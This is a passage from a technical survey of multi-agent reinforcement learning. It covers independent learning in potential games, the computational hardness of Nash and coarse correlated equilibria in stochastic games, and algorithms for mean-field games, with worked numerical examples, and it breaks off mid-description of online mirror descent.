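4. If its policy is on the list, it keeps it. Otherwise it still keeps it with probability λ, and with probability 1 − λ it switches to a random policy from the list.

Since nobody changes policy within a phase, each player faces a Markov decision process, and the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies. Step 4 prevents the endless swapping that simultaneous best responses can cause. If two players in the coin game have mismatched coins and λ is ½, the probability that exactly one of them switches after each phase is ½, so they need two phases on average to match.

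The method works in weakly acyclic games, where from any set of deterministic policies, some sequence of switches to strictly better best responses, by one player at a time, ends at a deterministic equilibrium. Team games and finite Markov potential games are weakly acyclic. The method still works when best responses can cycle, as long as every cycle has a way out, because random switching eventually leads out of the cycle.

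Arslan and Yüksel prove that if the phases are long enough, the players are at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired in every late phase. If the phases also grow fast enough, the policies converge with probability 1. Both results require that some sequence of joint actions lead from any state to any other, that ρ be small, and that δ be less than the smallest gap between different optimal Q-values, a gap the players don't know. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

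The simulation is a prisoner's dilemma whose state indicates, with 70% accuracy, whether both players cooperated in the last round. In one of its two equilibria, both players always defect, and in the other they cooperate after the signal for cooperation and defect otherwise. The table shows how often the players were at either equilibrium over 1,000 policy updates.

| Rounds per phase | Share of updates at an equilibrium |
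|---|---|
| 10 | 25.8% |
| 100 | 92.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |

This game has only two states and four policies per player, so a thousand rounds per phase is a lot of data for it.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows how poor the resulting equilibrium can be. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, gave both players the same payoff:

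| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both choosing A is the best equilibrium, and both choosing B is another. At first the learners explore almost at random, and against a random partner player 1 earns an average of −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. Player 2 also does best with C. Once both play C, which gives them 5, player 2 finds that switching to B earns 6, and player 1 then finds that switching to B earns 7. Both then keep playing B. If player 2 plays only A and B, player 1 prefers A only when player 2 plays it at least 77% of the time. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem relative overgeneralisation, because the worse equilibrium's actions earn more on average against an arbitrary partner.

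The amount of exploration affects which joint action the players reach. Suppose both start at C, and each plays a random action with a fixed probability ρ and otherwise its best action. If ρ is above 12%, the risk of −30 keeps player 2 from switching to B, and both stay at C. Between about 8% and 12%, player 2 moves to B but player 1 doesn't follow, so they settle on a joint action worth 6 that isn't an equilibrium. Below 8%, player 1 follows and they reach the joint action worth 7. Starting from C, they don't reach the joint action worth 11 at any exploration rate, even though they would stay there once they arrived.

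Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which learn a value for every joint action and track how often the partner plays each action. The two did similarly well. A joint-action learner can learn that the payoff is 11 when both choose A, but its partner rarely plays A, so it gives that payoff little weight. Claus and Boutilier therefore proposed optimistic exploration, which favours actions that could give a high payoff if the partner cooperates.

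Phase-based Q-learning has the same weakness. If both players start with random actions, λ is ½ and the phases are long enough to identify best responses, they end at 11 one third of the time and at 7 otherwise. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) notes that the earlier phase-based algorithms do not guarantee the best outcome for a team, and gives an independent learning algorithm that does. *MESA* (2024) instead trains exploration policies on related tasks to find joint actions with high rewards. It proves that in a version of the climbing game, the number of steps needed for uniform exploration grows at least in proportion to the number of joint actions.

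### Games with an approximate potential

Few games have an exact potential. In a Markov α-potential game, a player's gain from changing its policy differs from the change in the potential by at most α. Every game with bounded rewards satisfies this for a large enough α, so the definition is useful only when α is small. In the token game, when play starts in state 1, the players' gains from the four best-response switches add up to 9.86. The potential must return to its original value after these switches, so α is at least a quarter of the total, or 2.46. This is more than half the equilibrium value of holding the token, which is 4.

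Etesami's algorithm is a natural policy gradient method that keeps every action's probability away from zero. In the episodic version, players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples. With high probability, the largest gain any player could make by deviating, averaged over time, falls as T^(−1/4), apart from some fixed terms. In the fully online version, each player receives one sample per round and updates its policy only in the current state, with no pauses or restarts. The rate slows to T^(−2/15), so halving the part that shrinks takes about 180 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times in the episodic version. An earlier two-speed method by Maheshwari and colleagues also learns from one continuing run, but its guarantee holds only in the limit.

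Neither bound contains a mismatch coefficient, a factor that can make earlier bounds useless in large games. The fixed terms, which do not shrink with more play, depend on α, on any bias in the players' estimates and on how much one player's action can change the transition probabilities. The guarantee is therefore strongest when no single player has much influence on the state. Etesami applies the guarantee to congestion games in which the condition of each resource, such as a road or a machine, evolves separately.

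### Players with their own states

In other games, each player controls its own state, and the players affect one another only through rewards. *Learning ϵ-Nash Equilibrium Stationary Policies in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Qin and Etesami, 2024) gives the example of households with solar panels and batteries. A household's stored energy depends on its own consumption and the local weather, but the price it pays depends on everyone's demand. With ten households and 20 storage levels each, there are about 10 trillion joint states, but each household only has to learn about its own 20.

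Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, study Markov potential games in which players get only noisy observations of their own states. A player's best action may then depend on its whole history. They let each player base its actions on a window of its recent actions and observations, and assume that new observations steadily reduce the effect of its earlier beliefs. The resulting game nearly has a potential, and independent learning leads to an approximate equilibrium without communication.

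The amount of data needed can grow quickly with the length of the window, though it does not grow exponentially with the number of players. Suppose there are two actions and two observations. If each round halves the effect of earlier beliefs, seven rounds reduce it below 1%, and there are 16,384 possible sequences of that length. If each round reduces the effect by only 20%, the window needs 21 rounds, and there are 4.4 trillion possible sequences.

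Separate states also help when there is no potential. Qin and Etesami describe a player's behaviour by its occupancy measure, the long-run share of time the player spends in each state taking each action. With the other players' behaviour fixed, a player's average reward is a linear function of its own occupancy measure, so the stochastic game becomes a one-shot game with continuous actions. Each player estimates its own unknown transition probabilities while it learns. The method converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the game has a variationally stable equilibrium, roughly one towards which the players' combined gradients point.

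*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) removes the learning episodes from this method. For arbitrary rewards, each player's average regret against any fixed policy falls as T^(−1/2), so play approaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium. The current policies still converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium only under variational stability.

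### What the players must know and synchronise

As in zero-sum games, the guarantees assume that every player runs the same kind of algorithm, but the methods differ in how much coordination they need. For example, the safe step size of Leonardos and colleagues shrinks as the number of players grows, so a player must know how many others there are to calculate it. In their experiments, players also converged when each drew its own step size at random.

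| Method | What each player observes | What the players must synchronise |
|---|---|---|
| Independent policy gradient (Leonardos and colleagues) | The state, its own actions and rewards | Episodes and policy updates |
| Phase-based Q-learning (Arslan and Yüksel) | The state, its own actions and rewards | The start and end of each phase |
| Online natural gradient for α-potential games (Etesami) | The state, its own actions and costs | No episodes or restarts |
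| Separate states, with episodes (Qin and Etesami) | Its own state, actions and rewards | A signal at the end of each episode |
| Separate states, fully online (Etesami) | Its own state, actions and rewards | No episodes or signals |

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) shows that players using phase-based Q-learning can still reach equilibrium with high probability when their phases start and end at different times, if they use constant step sizes, which give old samples less and less weight.

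## Limits on reaching equilibrium in general games

Independent learners provably reach equilibrium in zero-sum games and in games with a potential. In general games they face two separate obstacles. A player who doesn't know the others' payoffs may lack the information to find an equilibrium, and computing one can take too long even for a player who knows the whole game.

### Learning without the others' payoffs

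*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) calls a learning rule uncoupled if each player acts only on its own payoffs and on what has happened so far. Independent learners are uncoupled, but Nash-Q learners are not, because they track everyone's rewards. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that in some families of games no simple uncoupled rule always leads to the Nash equilibrium.

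*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) defines a "simple" rule as one that is smooth, has no memory, and uses the players' current policies and a player's own payoffs to determine the direction in which that player's policy moves. Everyone can see the current policies. The rule succeeds if, in every game of the family, the players converge to the unique equilibrium from all starting points and small disturbances die out exponentially.

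The proof uses three players who are all indifferent between their actions at equilibrium. The following family of games has this property. Each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1's payoff depends on player 2's choice, player 2's on player 3's, and player 3's on player 1's. Let xᵢ be player i's probability of heads. Player i gains aᵢ − xⱼ by playing heads instead of tails, where j is the next player in the circle and aᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that only player i knows. Player i therefore prefers heads if xⱼ < aᵢ and tails if xⱼ > aᵢ. A deterministic equilibrium would require each player to choose differently from the next, which is impossible for three players in a circle. In the only equilibrium, player 2 plays heads with probability a₁, player 3 with probability a₂ and player 1 with probability a₃.

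As in the token game, each player's equilibrium policy depends on another player's payoffs. Suppose all three numbers are 0.5 and the players are at equilibrium, so player 1's rule leaves x₁ at 0.5. If a₃ were 0.6 instead, the equilibrium would have x₁ = 0.6, with the other two policies unchanged. Player 1 doesn't know a₃, so its rule must also leave x₁ unchanged at 0.6 and at every value in between. The rule therefore doesn't correct x₁ when it drifts, and the same is true of x₂ and x₃.

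An equilibrium can attract all nearby starting points only if a small region of them shrinks in volume as the players learn. The rate of shrinkage is the sum of the three players' tendencies to correct their own policies. Each of these is zero here, so the volume stays constant and the equilibrium cannot attract the whole region.

The theorem doesn't contradict the results for zero-sum games, because a player there can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own.

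### What memory and random search change

A rule with memory can forecast other players' strategies. Suppose each player in the circle follows its gradient but responds to the next player's probability of heads plus λ times the speed at which that probability is changing. Without the forecast (λ = 0), the players spiral away from equilibrium. They spiral inwards if λ is above 1/2. Multiplying all payoffs by k changes this threshold to 1/(2k), so with λ = 1 the players converge in the original game but spiral outwards if every payoff is 40% of its original size.

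*Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that this trade-off is general. For any equilibrium in which players randomise, some gradient rule with memory makes it stable, but every such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives two four-player games that have the same payoff tables and the same equilibrium but differ in who affects whom. The same forecasting rule can reach the equilibrium in one game but not in the other.

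Random search avoids the theorem in a different way. In Dean Foster and Young's regret testing, each player keeps a policy for a long block of rounds, occasionally trying other actions. If some other action would have earned clearly more, the player draws a new policy at random. Otherwise, the player usually keeps the old one. The players stop searching only when nobody has much to gain, which means they are near an equilibrium. This rule is uncoupled, and in two-player games it keeps play close to equilibrium most of the time.

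Such searches are slow. If every player must land within 0.05 of its equilibrium probability, random draws succeed about once in 100 attempts with two players and about once in 10 billion with ten. Cleverer rules cannot avoid the problem entirely, because the players hold different parts of the information that determines the equilibrium and can exchange it only through their actions. By counting how much they need to exchange, *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that every uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even if each has only two actions and a fixed approximation error is acceptable. With two players, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as some power of the number of actions.

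According to *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), some games have no continuous dynamics that lead only to Nash equilibria, or even only to approximate ones, however much the players know about everyone's payoffs.

### Why computing an equilibrium is hard

The standard measure of this difficulty is a class of problems called PPAD, which is defined by a problem called End of the Line. The problem concerns an enormous network of one-way links. Each point has at most one link in and at most one link out, so the network consists only of separate paths, closed loops and isolated points. A short program computes the neighbours of any point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other end of a path.

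Another end must exist, because the path has to stop somewhere, but the path may be too long to follow. If each point has a 100-digit binary label, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ points, and visiting them all at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into End of the Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD itself. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete, and nobody has found a fast general algorithm for it.

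One-shot games are a special case of stochastic games, so finding a stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, and so not much harder, even though a player with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Their proof uses an update that raises the probability of every action that does better than the current policy. The fixed points of this update are the stationary equilibria, and a set of policies that it barely changes is nearly an equilibrium. The search for such policies can be translated into End of the Line, with every end of a path giving an approximate equilibrium.

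This also makes the problem very unlikely to be NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as problems such as finding the best route through many cities. If it were NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP, which few researchers believe. Deng and colleagues see this as a reason to keep developing algorithms for general-sum games.

Zero-sum games are easier if the discount factor γ is fixed, because Shapley's iteration then needs few sweeps. But the number of sweeps grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor such as 0.999999999, which takes only nine digits to write, requires billions of sweeps. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, noted that the precise complexity of zero-sum games was still unknown when γ is not fixed.

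### Turn-based games as circuits

Equilibria can require randomness even in games where only one player chooses in each state, as the token game shows. These games are also PPAD-hard to solve, because their incentives can simulate the gates of a circuit.

Suppose that in state v, player 1 can take a sure payoff of 1/2 or move to state u. In u, player 2 chooses between 0 and 1, and player 1 earns 1 if the choice is 0 and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, player 1 should move to u if player 2 chooses 0 more than half the time, and take the sure payoff if player 2 chooses 1 more than half the time. If moving to u counts as 1 and taking the sure payoff as 0, player 1's best choice in v is the opposite of player 2's more frequent choice in u, so v acts as a NOT gate. Other small groups of states act as other gates.

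In these circuits, outputs can feed back into inputs. A loop of three NOT gates has no consistent assignment of zeros and ones. Its only solution sets every value to 1/2, as in the three-player circle above. Finding approximately consistent values for a large circuit of this kind is PPAD-hard, and a stationary equilibrium of the corresponding game would provide such values.

Hansen and Nie gave a simpler version of this construction and a concrete threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are on the same scale, finding a stationary equilibrium with an error below about 0.0006 is PPAD-hard, even with two players. They also showed that the difficulty of finding an exact equilibrium depends on the number of players:

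- **Two players:** The problem is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. If all the numbers in the game are fractions, there is an equilibrium whose probabilities are also fractions, such as 2/3 and 5/12 in the token game.
- **Three players:** The probabilities in the only stationary equilibrium can be irrational, so an algorithm cannot always write them down exactly as fractions.
- **Four players:** The problem is square-root-sum-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number.

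Two sums of square roots can be extremely close without being equal. For example, √10 + √11 and √5 + √18 differ by only about 0.0002. With more terms the gap can be much smaller, and nobody has proved that a moderate number of digits is always enough to tell which sum is larger.

### Correlated equilibria and stationary policies

In a one-shot game, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are easy to find, either with a linear program or by letting every player minimise regret. In stochastic games, these weaker alternatives to Nash equilibrium are hard to compute if the policy must be stationary. "The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games" (Daskalakis et al., 2022) shows that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players who take turns, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed approximation error.

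The reason is clearest in turn-taking games, where only one player has a choice in each state. A stationary policy with a shared signal draws a fresh recommendation in each round, based only on the current state. There is then nothing to coordinate, and the policy amounts to each player randomising alone. In the token game, the only stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore the Nash equilibrium.

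Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, asked whether the hardness disappears when signals can coordinate the players. They studied games in which both players affect the rewards but only one affects the next state. Coarse correlated equilibria in these games need not reduce to Nash equilibria, but finding a stationary one is still PPAD-complete.

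In the same games, regret-minimising learners efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium if the players share one random draw before play starts and use it to choose stationary policies for the whole game. Unlike a fresh draw in each round, a single draw can link the players' behaviour in different states and on different visits to the same state. Finding an optimal stationary correlated equilibrium is harder still, and *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) notes that it is NP-hard.

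### Policies that depend on the round

The problem becomes easy if policies may also depend on the round number, because the players can then use backward induction. With a discount factor of 3/4, rewards after round 17 make up less than 1% of the total possible value, so the players can treat round 17 as the last. The stage games in that round contain only immediate rewards, and a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of each. The resulting values go into the payoffs of the stage games in round 16, and so on back to round 1.

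In the token game this procedure even gives an approximate Nash equilibrium, because each stage game is one player's choice between two numbers. The calculation is the same as in value iteration. A stationary policy, however, must be the same in every round, so the players have no last round to start from and must solve for all states at once.

The linear programs grow quickly with the number of players. With ten players and five actions each, a stage game has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. Backward induction also requires knowing the rules of the game, which learners have to discover by playing.

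### Learning correlated equilibria from play

V-learning, which several groups developed around 2021, avoids tables of joint actions. For every state and round, each player keeps an estimate of the state's value and a regret-minimising rule for choosing among its own actions. After acting, the player adds its reward to its value estimate for the next state and uses the sum to update the current state's estimate and rule. With ten players and five actions each, the players together store 50 action probabilities per state and round.

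The result is an unwieldy coarse correlated equilibrium. To play it, the players jointly pick one of their visits to the current state during training and repeat the policies they used then. In the next state, they pick from the visits that had taken place by the time of the previously picked visit. Their play therefore depends on earlier picks as well as on the state and the round.

Daskalakis and colleagues designed SPoCMAR to learn a policy that depends only on the state and the round. It works in stages:

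1. Starting with the last round and moving backwards, the players use policies from earlier stages, together with uniformly random play, to reach as many states as possible in the current round.
2. In each state they reach, every player runs a regret-minimising rule on its own actions. As in R-Max, rarely reached states count as paying the highest possible reward.
3. The policy for that state and round becomes an equal mixture of the joint actions the players took there.
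4. When the players have covered all rounds, they test the new policy. If it often reaches states that were previously rare, they add it to their set of exploration policies and begin another stage. Otherwise they stop.

SPoCMAR was the first algorithm to learn a policy of this form without the number of samples growing exponentially with the number of players. Its bound is still large, at about H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, where H is the number of rounds, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions of any player and ε the error. For a game the size of Littman's soccer, with ten rounds and an error of 1, the bound is about 22 quintillion episodes before constants and logarithmic factors.

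V-learning and SPoCMAR both rely on shared randomness. The players reproduce the coordination they learned only if they use the same random number to pick a recorded round, like two players of chicken who let one coin decide who dares. V-learning needs shared random numbers only to play the finished policy, while SPoCMAR also needs them during learning because its exploration policies are themselves mixtures of joint actions. In both algorithms, each player sees only the states and its own actions and rewards.

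### Independent learners with low regret

A more demanding goal is for players to do well while they learn, without any shared randomness. Each player chooses its own policy in every episode, and no player should have been able to do better overall by using one fixed policy throughout. If all players achieve this, an equal mixture of the joint policies from all the episodes is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Simple learning rules achieve this in one-shot games.

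Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised algorithm, no efficient method can find a reasonably short list of policy combinations whose equal mixture is a coarse correlated equilibrium in general stochastic games. In each combination, the players randomise separately. The result holds even if a central computer that knows the game chooses all the policies.

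The proof builds a stochastic game by repeating a difficult one-shot game for many rounds. If the players' mixture draws from a short list of strategy combinations, a deviating player can watch the others' early actions, work out which combination they are probably using, and exploit it in later rounds. In the best case, 20 yes-or-no clues are enough to identify one combination out of a million. If the mixture is an equilibrium, the deviator cannot gain this way, which is possible only if the deviator's forecast of play in some round is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. An algorithm that produced the list quickly could therefore also be used to find approximate Nash equilibria of the one-shot game quickly.

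This argument does not apply to V-learning and SPoCMAR because they make new random picks during play. With 1,000 recorded joint actions in each of ten rounds, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of picks, far too many for a short list. Under SPoCMAR's policy, a deviator also learns nothing about the next pick from past actions.

### A quasi-polynomial algorithm

In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues showed that independent learners can achieve low regret in any discounted game, though not in polynomial time. Their method cuts the game off after H rounds and gives each player a separate learner for every state and round. Each learner favours actions with good Q-values and uses the latest Q-values to predict the next ones.

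The main difficulty is that a change in early play alters how often the players reach each later state, and therefore how much each later decision matters. The method deals with this by making early rounds learn slowly and late rounds learn quickly. Over T episodes, the step size for round h is proportional to T^(−α), with

α = [ 3(H − h) + 1 ] / (3H + 1)

With three rounds and a million episodes, the step sizes for the first, second and third rounds are proportional to 0.00006, 0.004 and 0.25.

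After T episodes of H rounds each, the largest gain from deviating falls as T^(−3/(3H+1)), even for deviations that depend on the whole history. Halving it takes about ten times as many episodes with three rounds and about 1,300 times as many with ten. With discounting, H only has to grow in proportion to log(1/ε) to reach accuracy ε, so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. It grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but much more slowly than an exponential.

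The number of episodes required is still impractical. With the token game's discount factor, rewards between 0 and 1 and a target error of 0.1, the method needs 16 rounds and, even if the constant in the bound were 1, more than 10²¹ episodes. In the paper's simulations of four small games, however, the possible gains from deviating shrank within 1,000 updates.

This version gives each player its exact Q-values after every episode. In a second version, the players estimate the Q-values from their own play, holding their policies fixed for blocks of episodes. The second version requires that every state be reached with at least some minimum probability as long as all players keep exploring.

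Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved a lower bound under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which holds that End of the Line requires exponential time. If so, then for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a short list of policy combinations whose mixture is a coarse correlated equilibrium when the permitted error shrinks as a power of the size of the game. They conclude that a quasi-polynomial algorithm is about the best possible, although a gap remains between the two bounds. The lower bound applies only to short lists, so it doesn't conflict with backward induction. It also doesn't rule out fast learning at a fixed error, where their bound on the number of episodes grows only polynomially with the number of players.

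### What each result assumes

| Goal | Result | Assumption behind the hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate stationary Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | PPAD problems have no fast algorithm |
| Exact stationary Nash equilibrium, four players taking turns | Square-root-sum-hard | Comparing sums of square roots has no fast algorithm |
| Stationary coarse correlated equilibrium from every state, fixed error | PPAD-hard | PPAD problems have no fast algorithm |
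| The same, averaged over starting states | PPAD-hard | As above if the error shrinks with the number of states; for a fixed error, also the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium that depends on the round | Polynomial time | None needed |
| Short list of independent policies, undiscounted game | No efficient algorithm | PPAD problems have no fast randomised algorithm |
| Short list of independent policies, discounted game | No polynomial-time algorithm when the error shrinks with the size of the game | Exponential time hypothesis for PPAD |

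The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, stated precisely in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), is that the circuit problem stays PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail. The result in the fourth row relies on this conjecture because averaging over starting states lets players behave badly in a few states, which breaks the corresponding gates. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that OpenAI has announced a proof of a stronger form of the conjecture. With that proof, the result needs no assumption beyond the hardness of PPAD.

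All the hardness results in the table concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm handles every game, but the games people care about may not be among the hard ones.

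## Mean-field games and the algorithms that solve them

Nash-Q's tables grow exponentially with the number of players, and so does the number of rounds that uncoupled learners need in the hardest games. This growth can be avoided in games with very many similar players. A driver choosing a road cares how many cars are on it but not who is driving them, and one more car hardly changes the traffic. A mean-field game therefore replaces the individual opponents with a distribution, the share of the population in each state taking each action. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced these games in the mid-2000s, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines independently developed the same idea at about the same time.

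The algorithms below require either the rules of the game or a simulator of the whole population. Two separate questions are how accurate their solutions are for a finite number of players and whether players can learn without a simulator.

### One player against a crowd

All players have the same states, actions, reward function and transition probabilities, and the game runs from round 0 to round T. Let νₜ be the population distribution in round t, where νₜ(s, a) is the share of players who are in state s and take action a. A player who takes action a in state s receives reward r(s, a, νₜ) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, νₜ). A policy gives a player's action probabilities for each round and each state the player can be in.

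Anyone who knows the whole sequence of distributions ν, called the population flow, faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy π and a flow ν that meet two conditions:

- **Optimality:** no policy earns more than π against ν.
- **Consistency:** ν is the flow that results when everyone uses π.

Guo and Laurière illustrate this with a game that has one state, one round and two actions, left and right. If a share p of the population chooses left, the reward is −βp for left and −β(1 − p) for right, where β is the strength of congestion. With β = 4 and p = 0.6, the reward is −2.4 for left and −1.6 for right. Everyone should then choose right, so a 60% share choosing left is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is an even split.

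Exploitability is how much more a single player could gain by deviating from π. One player in an infinite population has no effect on the flow, so the flow stays fixed at the one π produces. At p = 0.6, players average −2.08 and the better action gives −1.6, so exploitability is 0.48.

If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the distribution, at least one equilibrium exists. Guo and Laurière prove this with Kakutani's theorem, which Fink had used for stochastic games. Finding an equilibrium is harder. In an ordinary stochastic game, backward induction can start from the last round because the state describes every player. Here the last round's rewards depend on the population's distribution at that point, which depends on everyone's earlier choices. Values are therefore computed backwards from the last round, while the distribution evolves forwards from the first. *Monotone Inclusion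 Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) cites a 2024 result that the problem is PPAD-complete in general, so fast algorithms need some restriction on how players react to the population.

The mean-field approach removes the extra computation time that more players would require. Guo and Laurière timed twenty updates of two methods on a small road network. With 50 drivers, counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for finite games, took about 120 seconds. A mean-field method took 0.076 seconds, and its time hardly changed with the number of drivers. The comparison does not show that both methods were equally close to equilibrium after twenty updates.

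### Best respond, then recompute the population

The definition of equilibrium suggests an algorithm, fixed-point iteration:

1. Start with any population flow.
2. Compute a best response to it, working backwards from the last round.
3. Compute the flow that results if everyone uses this policy, working forwards from the first round.
4. Return to step 2 with the new flow.

If the flow stops changing, both conditions hold. In the two-action game, the flow never stops changing. Starting from p = 0.6, everyone moves right, then left, and keeps alternating forever.

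The iteration converges if one pass through steps 2 and 3 is a contraction. Guo and Laurière give a sufficient condition, L_BR × L_flow < 1, where L_BR limits how fast the best response changes with the flow and L_flow limits how fast the flow changes with the policy. With S states, A actions and transitions whose sensitivity to the crowd is at most L_P, they use

L_flow = Σₖ (L_P + SA)ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to T.

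With two states, two actions, T = 10 and transitions that don't depend on the population, this is 1,398,101. The best response must then hardly change with the population.

The restriction is even more severe in finite games. Contraction arguments need a unique best response to every crowd, and a unique best response is deterministic, because mixing two actions is optimal only if both are equally good. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a best response that varies continuously with the crowd must be the same for every crowd. Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Bench-MFG* that no interesting game with finitely many states and actions is contractive. Their example of a contractive game has two locations and a penalty for moving so high that everybody stays put, however crowded it gets.

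### Smoother responses and smaller steps

One remedy is the smoothed best response that independent learners use in zero-sum games, also called a softmax response. At temperature τ = 0.5, the share that responds to p by choosing left is

B(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(8(2p − 1)))

The response is now continuous, but it is still too steep for the updates to converge. Starting from p = 0.6, successive updates give 0.168, 0.995 and 0.0004. Near the even split, the slope of B is −β/(2τ) = −4, so each update reverses a small deviation and makes it four times as large.

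The other remedy is damping, which moves the population only part of the way to the response:

p ← (1 − α)p + αB(p)

A small deviation now changes by a factor of 1 − α − 4α = 1 − 5α, which lies between −1 and 1 when α is below 0.4.

| Weight α | Factor per update near the even split | Result from p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | swings between almost 0 and almost 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | swings between about 0.37 and 0.63 |
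| 0.3 | −0.5 | converges, overshooting less each time |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.514 after one update, 0.500 after two |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | converges slowly from one side |

Guo and Laurière prove that any α below 2/(1 + β/(2τ)), which is 0.4 here, gives convergence from every starting point in this game. Their theorem for general games requires that the mismatch between a flow and the response to it grow by at least m and at most M for each unit of distance between two flows. Damping then gives convergence if α < 2m/M². In the two-action game m is 1 and M is 5, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for α below 0.08.

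As in zero-sum games, a higher temperature stabilizes the updates but makes the answer less accurate. Suppose the reward for choosing left is 1 higher than before. In the true equilibrium 62.5% of players choose left, but at temperature 0.5 the softmax updates settle at about 60%. Undamped updates are certain to converge only at temperatures above 2, where the share has dropped to about 56%.

Damping does not always help. Suppose players prefer the more popular choice, so that left has payoff 4p and right has payoff 4(1 − p). An even split is still an equilibrium, but the slope of the response there is now +4, so each update multiplies a deviation by 1 − α + 4α = 1 + 3α, which exceeds 1 for every positive α. With α = 0.1, a population that starts at 51% left drifts further left at every update until almost everyone chooses left. This is close to another equilibrium, because when everyone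 chooses left, left has payoff 4 and right has payoff 0. The algorithm still finds an equilibrium, but it cannot find the even split unless it starts there.

In some games, several populations, such as commuters and lorry drivers, respond to one another's distributions. Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms...*, derive explicit conditions under which smoothed updates contract in such games. These conditions depend only on bounds on how fast each population's rewards and transitions change. The conditions also give a rate at which the equilibria of finite-horizon games approach those of the infinite-horizon game as the horizon grows.

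### Monotonicity, or aversion to crowds

Congestion and herding differ in a way that applies to games of any size. Lasry and Lions identified the condition that separates them. Transitions must not depend on the population, and for any two different distributions ν and ν′,

Σ [ r(s, a, ν) − r(s, a, ν′) ] [ ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a) ] < 0

where the sum runs over all states and actions. When people move towards certain states and actions, rewards there must fall relative to rewards elsewhere. In the two-action game the sum is −8(p − p′)² with congestion and +8(p − p′)² with herding.

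Under this condition there is only one equilibrium flow. Suppose (π, ν) and (π′, ν′) were equilibria with different flows. Then π earns at least as much as π′ against ν, and π′ earns at least as much as π against ν′. Because transitions don't depend on the crowd, a player using π visits states and actions with the frequencies in ν whichever crowd it faces, so its total reward against ν′ is the sum of r(s, a, ν′) ν(s, a) over states, actions and rounds. Adding the two inequalities shows that the sum in the condition, taken over all rounds, is at least zero. But monotonicity makes that sum negative when the flows differ, so they must be the same.

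Two popular algorithms rely on this condition. The older is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 for ordinary games:

1. Compute a best response to the average of all past flows.
2. Compute the flow that results if everyone uses it.
3. Add this flow to the average, with weight 1/k at update k.

In the two-action game with congestion, the best response keeps switching between left and right, but after k updates the average share of people choosing each action is within 1/(2k) of an even split, so the algorithm's output is the average. Dividing the average share of people who are in a state and take a given action by the average share in that state gives the policy's probability of that action. If transitions depend on the crowd, this policy need not reproduce the average flow exactly. The convergence proof under monotonicity covers a continuous-time version of the algorithm.

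Online mirror descent never computes a best response. It starts with equal running totals for all actions and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the flow that the current policy produces.
2. Compute the Q-values of the current policy against this flow.
3. Add η times these Q-values to a running total for each action in each state and round.
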